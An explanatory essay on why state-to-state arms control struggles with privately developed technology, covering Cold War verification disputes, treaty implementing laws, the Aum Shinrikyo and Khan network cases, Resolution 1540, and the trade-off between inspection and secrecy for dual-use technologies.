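# Arms control and private technology developers: why treaties between states fall short, and what including industry has achieved

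## Arms control and the assumptions of the Cold War treaties

Arms control is the practice by which states restrain, usually by agreement, the weapons they develop, build, hold or use. The best-known examples are the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the term also covers the ban on anti-personnel landmines and the informal groups in which supplier states coordinate their export licences. An arms-control regime is a treaty or arrangement of this kind together with the rules, bodies and practices that apply it. The parties to these regimes are governments, but much of the technology that governments now worry about comes from private developers, meaning companies, universities, open-source projects and individuals that create a technology without being organs of a state. The purpose and workings of the older regimes help explain why they have trouble with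 such developers.

### Aims and types

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They started from the observation that potential enemies share some interests, and named three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to lower the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence of a war if one breaks out. These aims do not necessarily require fewer weapons. Michael Krepon, a historian of the field, noted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that Schelling and Halperin allowed for more of some weapons as well as fewer, and for tacit restraint as well as signed treaties. They saw arms control as part of military strategy, which sets it apart from disarmament.

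Krepon collected other definitions from the time in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Henry Kissinger wanted measures that kept two retaliatory forces in balance. Robert Bowie included any agreement among several powers to regulate some part of their military capability. Donald Brennan's test was that control measures should remove much more danger than they add. The parties in all these definitions are states, and none includes companies that might invent the next weapon.

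*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts arms control regimes by the stage of a weapon's life at which they intervene. Non-proliferation agreements, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, keep the technology behind a weapon from spreading. Bans forbid states to develop, make or stockpile a weapon even if they have the technology. Limitation treaties cap how many of a weapon each side may hold. Rules on use restrict only what armed forces do with their weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, outlawed the use of poison gas in war but left possession legal.

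These types of agreement affect private developers to very different degrees. A cap on deployed missiles applies to a government's own arsenal, and a rule on use applies to the conduct of its soldiers. Non-proliferation agreements and production bans affect whoever makes the materials and equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a production ban, was the first treaty to regulate private industry extensively.

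### How the classic treaties worked

In the US–Soviet limitation treaties, the two governments picked an object large enough to count, agreed on a number, and checked each other's count. SALT I, concluded in 1972, limited launchers, which were missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Each side counted the other's launchers with national technical means, its own satellites and sensors that worked without the other side's cooperation. Both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work the security-policy outlet War on the Rocks discusses, point out that silos suited this method well because they are large, stay in place, and resemble few civilian structures.

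Satellites could not see inside a factory or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so the later treaties added on-site inspections. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the two sides destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres while inspectors watched. Each side also kept inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviets monitored one in Magna, Utah, that belonged to a private company, Hercules.

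START I (1991) combined satellites with on-site visits and detailed declarations of holdings that inspectors could check. Its last successor was New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

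Three assumptions underlie this method:

- States are the only actors that matter, so an agreement among governments settles what happens.
- Technology changes gradually, so a text that takes years to negotiate still fits its object when it enters into force.
- Compliance can be checked, by means that each side will accept on its own territory.

Critics of the model often treat these as things that were true until recently. The Cold War itself was less orderly.

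### The assumptions during the Cold War

Private contractors built American missiles throughout the Cold War, but they made little difference to the negotiators. The government was in practice their only customer, so a limit on what it could deploy also limited what they could sell. This does not hold for technologies with many buyers. Even during the Cold War, people outside government supplied some of the ideas. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear dangers, backed using sealed automatic seismic stations to monitor a test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the proposal in a letter to President Kennedy, and official negotiators discussed it for months.

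Of the treaties' assumptions, the belief that technology moved slowly fits the period worst. SALT I capped launchers just as both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile, and the number of warheads rose for years within that limit. Estimates of which nuclear tests could be detected also changed quickly. In August 1958 experts from both blocs agreed in Geneva on a network of 160 to 170 land-based control posts, which they expected to identify 90% of underground events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how new American test data had raised that threshold to about 20 kilotons by January 1959, and how a physicist at the RAND Corporation then calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity might give a signal up to 300 times weaker.

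In 1959, a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell from a 5-kiloton explosion. Later research lowered that estimate, and by the early 1970s the accepted figure was about zero.

Governments mostly signed treaties on things they could check and left the rest out, which explains much of the nuclear treaties' good record on verification. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has no inspection provisions because it does not cover underground explosions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, however, covers a weapon that is easy to hide. Ford (2021), who had recently been the senior US official for arms control, recalls in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* that the Soviet Union kept an unlawful weapons programme despite the convention.

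### Three inspections or seven

Verification means gathering evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement and judging that evidence. In the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the judging caused an open quarrel. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western powers wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious events. In 1961 the United States was asking for twenty visits a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev often said that three would do and that any more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the official documents.

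A misunderstanding made matters worse. In late 1962 Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. The Soviet side came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections, but Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to accept what he took to be the American offer, and Kennedy had to tell him that the United States had not made it.

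Kennedy refused the Soviet offer of two or three inspections largely for political rather than seismological reasons. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby, who worked on the test ban at the agency, writes that Kennedy thought the Senate would never approve so few when the government had recently asked for twenty. Khrushchev had risked some of his standing with the Soviet military by making the offer, and he took the refusal badly. In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven, but the Soviet Union stayed at two or three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*.

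The American retreat was due partly to better earthquake records. By August 1962, the American estimate was that only 10 to 15 Soviet events a year above the relevant magnitude would remain unidentified. But that estimate could not settle whether the right number of visits was seven or three. The answer depends on how likely detection must be to deter cheating, and on what a government will risk for extra certainty, in exposed secrets or lost votes at home. Richards and Zavales similarly argue that seismologists can estimate what a network will detect, but whether that is acceptable is ultimately a political question. Some contemporaries thought the remaining gap was hardly one of substance. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that Washington, by asking for seven, had tacitly admitted that a minimal number was enough.

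The two sides disagreed over how inspections would run as well as how many there would be. By April the US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty that did not allow small underground tests. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev said he would now allow no inspections. Ten days later the negotiators initialled a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the end of the 1960s, seismologists had the capability that Washington had wanted in 1963.

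### Private arms makers before the Cold War

Governments had tried to deal with private arms manufacturers a generation earlier, with little success. In Article 8 of the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919), members agreed that private manufacture of munitions "is open to grave objections" and asked the League's Council to advise on how to prevent its "evil effects". In 1921 a League commission listed accusations that arms firms had stirred up war scares, bribed officials and spread false reports about other countries' armaments.

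The treaties meant to follow never came into force. In 1925 governments signed a convention on the arms trade, but too few ratified it. States without arms factories complained that it would make their imports public while leaving the producing countries' output secret. A League commission then drafted a convention on private manufacture, which stalled in 1929 over whether state arsenals should also have to report. At the Disarmament Conference in 1934 the United States proposed licences for all manufacturers and a standing international body to supervise them. Britain and others resisted permanent inspection, and the conference ended without a treaty. Licensing survived only in national law. From 1935 American arms makers had to register with their government and obtain a licence for each export.

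Civilian industry also complicated arms control. In the League's preparatory talks of 1926–27, delegates argued over whether to regulate civil aviation, since an air force could convert civilian aircraft to military use. Ford describes this as a problem of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and weapons uses. The delegates could not agree on how to measure air power either. They considered total engine horsepower, payload and the number of personnel, and each measure had supporters whose own air forces it favoured.

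Private interests were also represented at the negotiations. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to extend the naval limits they had agreed to in Washington five years earlier. Three American shipbuilding companies paid a publicist, William Shearer, to attend, and he gave journalists and naval officers material opposing a compromise with Britain. The arrangement became public in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for another quarter of a million dollars he said they owed him, and the Senate held hearings.

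The lobbyist probably took too much credit for the conference's failure. Ford attributes the breakdown to a disagreement between London and Washington over cruisers, in which both governments were also concerned about Japan. The episode is better evidence that companies with a stake in a treaty will try to influence it than that one lobbyist could make it fail.

### What has changed

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* observed that no treaty now caps strategic nuclear weapons, for the first time since 1972. Inspections under New START had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data. President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year. The United States let the offer lapse and asked for a new treaty that includes China,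 but China has refused to take part. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026".

On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Some older arrangements survive. For example, the United States and Russia still notify each other of certain missile launches.

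In *New technologies and armament* (2020), Bauer, then director of studies at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributed the collapse of earlier treaties to great-power competition and treated technology as a separate source of strain. The end of New START fits that account. The treaty failed because it was an arrangement for two governments in a world with a third large arsenal, not because of private technology.

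Technology nevertheless strains arms control. Bauer noted that key developments now take place in companies and universities in a growing number of countries, and that do-it-yourself communities in computing and biology are increasingly important. According to the US National Science Foundation, the federal government paid for about two-thirds of American research and development in 1964 but less than a fifth in 2022, when businesses paid for about three-quarters.

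The sectors that matter most for security show the same pattern:

- **AI:** Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 traced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry.
- **Biotechnology:** the members of the main American drug makers' association reported about $100 billion of research spending in 2022, roughly twice the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the chief public funder.
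- **Space:** a single company, SpaceX, carried out about half of the world's orbital launches in 2024.

Comparable totals for offensive cyber tools are hard to find because both states and vendors keep their work secret. Van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs (2022), in *Shifting sands of strategic stability*, judged these tools the fastest to spread of ten emerging weapon technologies because they are largely intangible and useful for almost anything.

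The same study, from February 2022, also suggests that states still matter. It found that most of the ten technologies were still so complex to produce, in forms that could upset the nuclear balance, that only major military powers were likely to manage it. That judgement is hardest to defend for AI, because companies now train the most capable systems and governments are among their customers.

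## How a treaty between states comes to bind a company

An arms-control treaty creates duties only for the states that join it. A chemical company cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and if it made nerve gas for a customer, it would be committing a crime only if its own country had a law against doing so. A state that joins the treaty therefore has to pass an implementing law to make the treaty's duties binding on people and companies. An agency applies that law by issuing licences, collecting reports and checking what firms do, and prosecutors charge firms that break it. If this process fails, foreign governments can complain to the state, but they can rarely do anything to the company.

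### Duties in the chemical and biological treaties

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out these steps in more detail than any other arms-control text. As reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it requires each member to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (individuals, and organisations such as companies) on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. The ban must include penal law, which may mean criminal or administrative sanctions, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

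In 2013 the members agreed on a minimum that every country needs, even one with no relevant industry. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists seven "initial measures":

- definitions of the treaty's terms
- controls on toxic chemicals and on those in the treaty's schedules, with reporting of imports and exports
- a list of prohibited activities
- penalties
- application of the penal law to acts committed abroad
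- a legal basis for issuing regulations
- a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and other members.

Countries with chemical plants covered by the treaty need further rules. An OPCW checklist for legislators includes a requirement that people and companies report to the National Authority, which uses their data to write the country's declarations. OPCW inspectors can then visit the plants to check the declarations.

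These steps can take years, even in a country with ample legal expertise. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules for industry at the end of 1999. For more than two and a half years, the government was obliged to declare the country's chemical plants but had no working rules requiring companies to supply the information. Courts also decide how far such a law extends. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox, ruling that the implementing law did not cover an ordinary local assault.

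Article VII leaves a gap for multinational companies. Within its territory, a state must apply the ban to people and companies alike, but for conduct abroad it must extend its penal law only to individuals who are its nationals. If a company makes a banned chemical at a foreign plant, its home state must be able to prosecute any of its citizens who took part, but the treaty doesn't require it to make the company itself liable. Some countries hold companies liable anyway.

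The Biological Weapons Convention addresses the same subject in one sentence, Article IV. Each state must take "any necessary measures" to stop anyone from developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The article does not mention companies, penalties or a national authority. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, quotes it in full in *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* and explains that the necessary measures depend on each country's circumstances and legal system.

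CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025), a report on talks in Geneva about strengthening the convention, stresses that the treaty is between states rather than governments, so it applies to everything that happens within a member state, not only to government laboratories. But the convention has no inspectors, and CBW Events argues that without routine visits by an international inspectorate, states have less reason to keep their national controls rigorous.

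### When the state answers for the company

If a company helps to arm another country, its home state is usually not responsible for the company's act under general international law. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of private parties that exercise governmental powers or act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. For other private conduct, a state is responsible only for its own failure to take reasonable steps against it, which lawyers call a failure of due diligence.

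The International Court of Justice applied this distinction to Iran in 1980. It found that the militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 were not at first acting for the state, and that Iran was then responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved the occupation, the militants' acts became Iran's own. By the same reasoning, a firm's secret sale of weapons equipment is not an act of the exporting country, but that country may still have broken its obligations if it had no licensing law or ignored warnings about the firm. A government that regulated carefully can escape responsibility even when the damage is great.

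The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, has a stricter rule. The rule came out of a dispute over whether companies should be in space at all. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that space activities be carried out "solely and exclusively by States" (UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session*, 1962). The United States wanted to leave room for private enterprise, although it set up a government-driven monopoly, Comsat, for satellite communications. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) describes the settlement as "private activity but public responsibility". A UN resolution of December 1963 set out this principle, and Article VI of the treaty repeated the resolution's wording almost word for word.

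Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. A company's breach of the treaty therefore counts as the state's breach, and nobody has to show that the government was careless. Aoki, Jah and Hobe add that this holds whatever the state's own space law contains.

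But the treaty does not define "national activities", and von der Dunk distinguishes three readings. Some lawyers take the phrase to mean activities by a state's nationals, including its companies. Others tie it to the state that launched the object, to match the treaty's separate rule on liability for damage. The third reading covers whatever falls under a state's jurisdiction, by territory or nationality, since a state can only control what is subject to its law. The choice matters if, for example, a company buys a satellite that is already in orbit. If the company's home state took no part in the launch, the launch-based reading would free that state from responsibility for how the company uses the satellite. The jurisdiction-based reading would keep the home state responsible, though it often makes several states responsible for the same activity.

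In 2018, a small American company, Swarm Technologies, launched four miniature satellites on an Indian rocket after the Federal Communications Commission had refused to approve them because they might be too small to track. Swarm later paid a $900,000 penalty under American communications law to settle the case. Some American lawyers argue that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty imposes nothing on a company on its own until Congress passes a law and gives an agency the job of supervising compliance.

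No major weapons treaty has adopted the space rule. The superpowers accepted it when only a handful of states could reach orbit and almost no private space industry existed to object. Launches are also easy to see and trace. A government that accepted the same responsibility for every chemical distributor or gene laboratory would take on far more risk.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the missing law

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara. In 1989 it became a registered religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and made the police wary of interfering. From 1990 its members tried to make biological weapons, first botulinum toxin and then anthrax, and in 1993 they sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax over part of Tokyo. Japan had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1982 and had a law implementing it, but the law did not help because the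 authorities did not know what the group was doing.

Aum found chemical weapons easier to make. It bought ingredients through companies it controlled, and in 1993 its chemist Masami Tsuchiya produced sarin, a nerve agent, in a laboratory. The group then built a factory, Satyan 7, in the village of Kamikuishiki near Mount Fuji and planned to make about 70 tonnes there. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but had not ratified it, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1997. Producing sarin was not yet a crime under Japanese law.

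On 27 June 1994 members of the group released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving Aum. The attack killed eight people. Police at first focused on a local resident who had reported the gas and whose wife was among the injured. In July people living near the Kamikuishiki compound complained of fumes. Investigators took soil samples, and in November the laboratory found a residue that sarin leaves behind. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun published the finding on 1 January 1995, and Aum responded by disguising the factory and destroying most of its stock.

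The police prepared a large raid for late March. Aum's leaders expected it and had a new, impure batch of sarin made in haste. On 20 March they sent five men to release it on Tokyo subway trains. More than a dozen people died and thousands needed treatment. Within weeks the Japanese parliament passed a law to implement the chemical treaty and a special law against sarin. Japan ratified the treaty in September.

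The late law alone does not explain the attack. Murder was already a crime, and after Matsumoto the police had a reason to investigate anyone with a link to sarin. But a ban on producing sarin would have given them a separate charge in November 1994, when they had soil evidence but could not yet connect Aum to the killings. The treaty's system of declarations would have helped less, because a group hiding a factory would not declare it. Requiring chemical suppliers to check their customers might have exposed Aum's purchases earlier.

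### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm, a subcontractor of the European uranium-enrichment company Urenco. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel and, at higher concentrations, for bombs. Khan took centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of who made the parts back to Pakistan, where he built an enrichment programme largely by ordering from European companies. He often ordered components or unfinished pieces that the export lists of the time did not cover. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

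By the late 1980s Khan and his associates were selling as well as buying. They supplied Iran, North Korea and then Libya, which from 1997 sought a complete enrichment plant with some 10,000 centrifuges. No single firm had to know the whole plan. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, coordinated orders. Centrifuge components were machined at a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, where a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised the work. Workshops in Turkey supplied electrical parts, and a South African firm built the system for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges. Goods passed through Dubai, where their origin and destination were easy to hide.

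In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted the ship BBC China to the Italian port of Taranto, where they found Malaysian-made centrifuge components bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

Malaysia belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its police found that Scomi had broken no law. The company's management said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia's agreement with the international nuclear inspectors covered nuclear material, and a machine shop cutting metal cylinders had none. Parliament did not pass a comprehensive export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act, until 2010. Courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland later convicted a few of the network's engineers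 and businessmen.

Khan himself ran a government laboratory, and under the general rules a state can be responsible for an official's acts even when he exceeds his orders. Pakistan's government said it had not known about the sales. Pakistan had also never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so other states could not hold it to that treaty's obligations.

### Resolution 1540

In February 2004 President George W. Bush used the Khan case to press for a binding UN rule on private proliferation. On 28 April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member without a signature or ratification.

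The resolution requires all states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against any non-state actor that makes, acquires, transfers or uses nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, or attempts, assists or finances such acts. States must also account for and physically protect related materials and control their export, transit and brokering, with penalties for violations. This goes further than the older treaties and addresses most of what Khan's suppliers did. *Trading Emerging Technologies* (Jones, 2021) explains that governments apply this duty to exporters by putting sensitive items on control lists, and that most countries with export controls add a "catch-all" rule under which an unlisted item can also need a licence if it may be meant for a weapon.

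Two of the resolution's definitions limit how far it applies to private developers. It defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A company that ships goods with a valid licence probably falls outside that definition, so much depends on whether the government issues licences carefully. Related materials are those covered by the relevant treaties and supplier arrangements or included on national control lists, which leaves out a new technology that nobody has listed. The resolution mentions industry once, in a paragraph that "calls upon" states to find ways to "work with and inform industry" about its obligations, whereas it uses "decides" for binding duties.

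The resolution "was not easily adopted", according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In the open debate beforehand, Pakistan and India were among the states that questioned whether the Council's fifteen members should write laws for all other states. The Council left the design of those laws to each state, and set up a committee to collect reports but no inspectorate.

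### How many states have the laws

The best figures are for chemical weapons. In March 2026, OPCW (2026) reported that 131 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had laws covering all the initial measures and 36 had laws covering some. The other 26 had no such law or had sent no information. Nearly three decades after the treaty took effect, almost a third of its members lack a complete basic law or have not shown that they have one.

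The number of members with complete laws is rising slowly, from 118 in OPCW (2021) to 128 in February 2025 (OPCW, 2025). At the average pace since 2021, the remaining 62 would need about twenty years. Outside help can speed this up. Lawmakers from the Marshall Islands visited the OPCW's headquarters in July 2025 to work on a draft, and their country adopted the law in September.

These totals are based on governments' own reports. In the OPCW's 2025 survey, 136 members replied, and staff reused the previous year's entry for most of the others. Only nine of the 27 countries then without a reported law replied. Some countries reported weaker laws than they had earlier, which the OPCW attributed partly to poor record-keeping. The survey also cannot show whether anyone enforces the laws. All but one member have a National Authority, but that can be a well-staffed regulator or one official with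 other duties.

Most official figures on Resolution 1540 track administrative steps rather than legislation. According to a United Nations account of a Security Council meeting in August 2025, 185 states had filed a first report and eight still had not after 21 years. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that 157 states have a national contact point and that a full review of the resolution's implementation is due in 2027. Its one figure on legislation is that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, have export-control laws. The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation like the OPCW to keep a comparable count.

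Governments have ordinary reasons for the delay. CBW Events mentions competition for parliamentary time and a lack of money for enforcement. A country without a chemical industry may see little point in a chemical weapons law, although the Khan network showed that suppliers can set up wherever controls are weak.

### Direct duties or better national laws

Some lawyers would like international law to bind companies directly. They point out that a company can work in a dozen countries and place its riskiest business in the one with the weakest law, and that its home state often has no duty to punish it for what it does abroad. International law already binds individuals directly. Bruno Tesch's firm supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and in 1946 a British military court sentenced him and his deputy to death. The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group that works on chemical and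 biological weapons, later drafted a convention that would make developing such weapons an international crime for any person, whatever their nationality or office.

Governments have not adopted that draft, and they have been even more reluctant to hold companies criminally responsible. The British court tried Tesch and his colleagues, but not the firm. When states negotiated the International Criminal Court in 1998, France proposed letting it try companies as well as people. The proposal failed, partly because many legal systems did not recognise corporate crime.

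Duties placed directly on companies can work when an international body controls access to something the companies want, as in deep-sea mining. The International Seabed Authority, a treaty body, signs contracts with companies that want to explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters, and it can fine them or suspend their rights. It can enforce these terms because no company can get a recognised right to those minerals without it. Each company also needs a state to sponsor it. In 2011 an international tribunal advised that a sponsoring state is not liable for damage its company causes if the state has passed adequate laws and made reasonable efforts to enforce them. No international body controls access to chemistry or machine tools in the way the Authority controls access to seabed minerals.

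The alternative is to improve national laws, which is where most official effort goes. The OPCW comments on draft bills and pairs experienced authorities with newer ones. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has published a voluntary guide to export controls and, according to the United Nations, agreed to offer states examples of laws from different regions and legal systems. Supporters point out that only states have police who can search a factory and arrest its manager. Proposals to license and inspect large AI training runs also depend on national laws and enforcement.

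The two cases favour better national laws. Aum ignored the law on murder and would have ignored an international duty too, and Khan's brokers already knew they had something to hide. A Malaysian licensing rule, by contrast, could have made Scomi and an official ask what the cylinders were for. The argument for direct duties is stronger for conduct abroad, but states could cover much of that conduct themselves by making companies, as well as citizens, liable for weapons work in other countries.

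Large companies sometimes apply strict rules in countries that lack them. According to UNODA, the logistics group DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, US and EU sanctions lists, under policies that apply across its business in more than 220 countries and territories. DHL has a great deal to lose from a US or EU sanctions case. A small trader or workshop has less at stake and fewer staff to check customers. The OPCW has been preparing "Know Your Customer" guidelines on chemical sales for firms of that size, and experts were still reviewing them in December 2025.

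## Why dual-use technology makes inspection costly

A national law can oblige a company to admit international inspectors, but a government will pass one only if it can accept what the inspectors may learn. A visit to confirm that a site holds no banned weapons can also reveal its defences, its other products and its production methods. This loss of secrecy matters more than the expense of the inspectors' pay and travel, and it is greater with dual-use technology. Inspectors have to look closely to tell a weapons programme from ordinary business, and ordinary business is often what a company most wants to keep secret.

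### The trade-off between transparency and security

Two rivals could often reach the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their arms, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can always dispel that fear by opening its territory until cheating would be obvious, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states hold back because the same openness could help an enemy attack them or win an arms race.

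Monitoring must therefore make detection likely enough to deter cheating. It must also reveal so little about military use that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If monitoring strict enough to deter cheating would reveal too much, no agreement is possible.

The formal model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each round the watching state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes costly action, such as war or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm in secret. A secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The state will keep the agreement if

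δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better the state would do once armed than if its rival caught and punished it, and δ, a number below 1, discounts future gains. The left side is what the state could lose, weighted by the chance that its effort is detected. The right side is what it can expect to gain, minus the cost of trying. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet.

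In Coe and Vaynman's model, the obstacle to an agreement is that monitoring also reveals militarily useful information. If it did not, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always support an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman also prove in their appendix that, without an agreement, a state keeps monitors out even when everyone knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict, so a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of a hidden weapon.

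### Iraq, battleships and missiles

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to visit both, because the palaces were big enough to hide weapons work and the Office was responsible for concealing the programmes. But the visits could also reveal how Saddam was protected, since he lived in the palaces and the Office ran his personal security. The United States was meanwhile supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American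 officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one. Armies and air forces were harder to limit because reservists could return to their units and aircraft factories could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused. According to British cabinet papers from 1932 and 1933, the country's stocks of war material had run low, and inspectors would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

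The negotiators of the INF Treaty made inspection less revealing. In the early 1980s the United States proposed visits to any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such visits to their own factories either. From 1986 they worked towards the system adopted in the treaty, which monitored a single plant with a sensor at its exit. The sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

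By Coe and Vaynman's count, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The evidence is limited because nobody can measure the severity of the trade-off directly. Researchers have to infer it from what officials said, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always claim that they are worried about secrecy. The British papers are strong evidence because the ministers were talking to each other in private.

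Coe and Vaynman's theory is encouraging for treaties that cover industry. They expect inspection to be safer where civilian firms with no security role own the sites, since such sites hold few military secrets. They use this to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. However, their model includes only states and leaves out the secrets a company would want to keep from competitors.

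### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so calling a technology "dual-use" cannot explain why governments have limited some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two variables instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on whether the two look different, are developed differently and appear in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one to the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish because it looks unlike a cargo ship. Biotechnology is hard to distinguish, partly because dangerous microbes are invisible to the naked eye and also have peaceful uses. Low distinguishability increases the minimum access inspectors need to be sure of what they are seeing.

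Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is high for cheap technologies with many applications. States accept less inspection of highly integrated technologies because each visit exposes more information unrelated to the agreement. For example, inspectors checking that a drone factory makes no armed drones might learn how its commercial models store power, and an enemy could use their reports to choose targets in a war.

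| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Agreement is easiest (long-range missiles after 1970) | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted visits (warships, aircraft) | Agreement is least likely (cyber weapons, spacecraft after 1970) |

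Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 weapon technologies. They divided some of these by period, which gave 29 episodes. They rated 23 as strong support for the theory, one as moderate and five as neutral.

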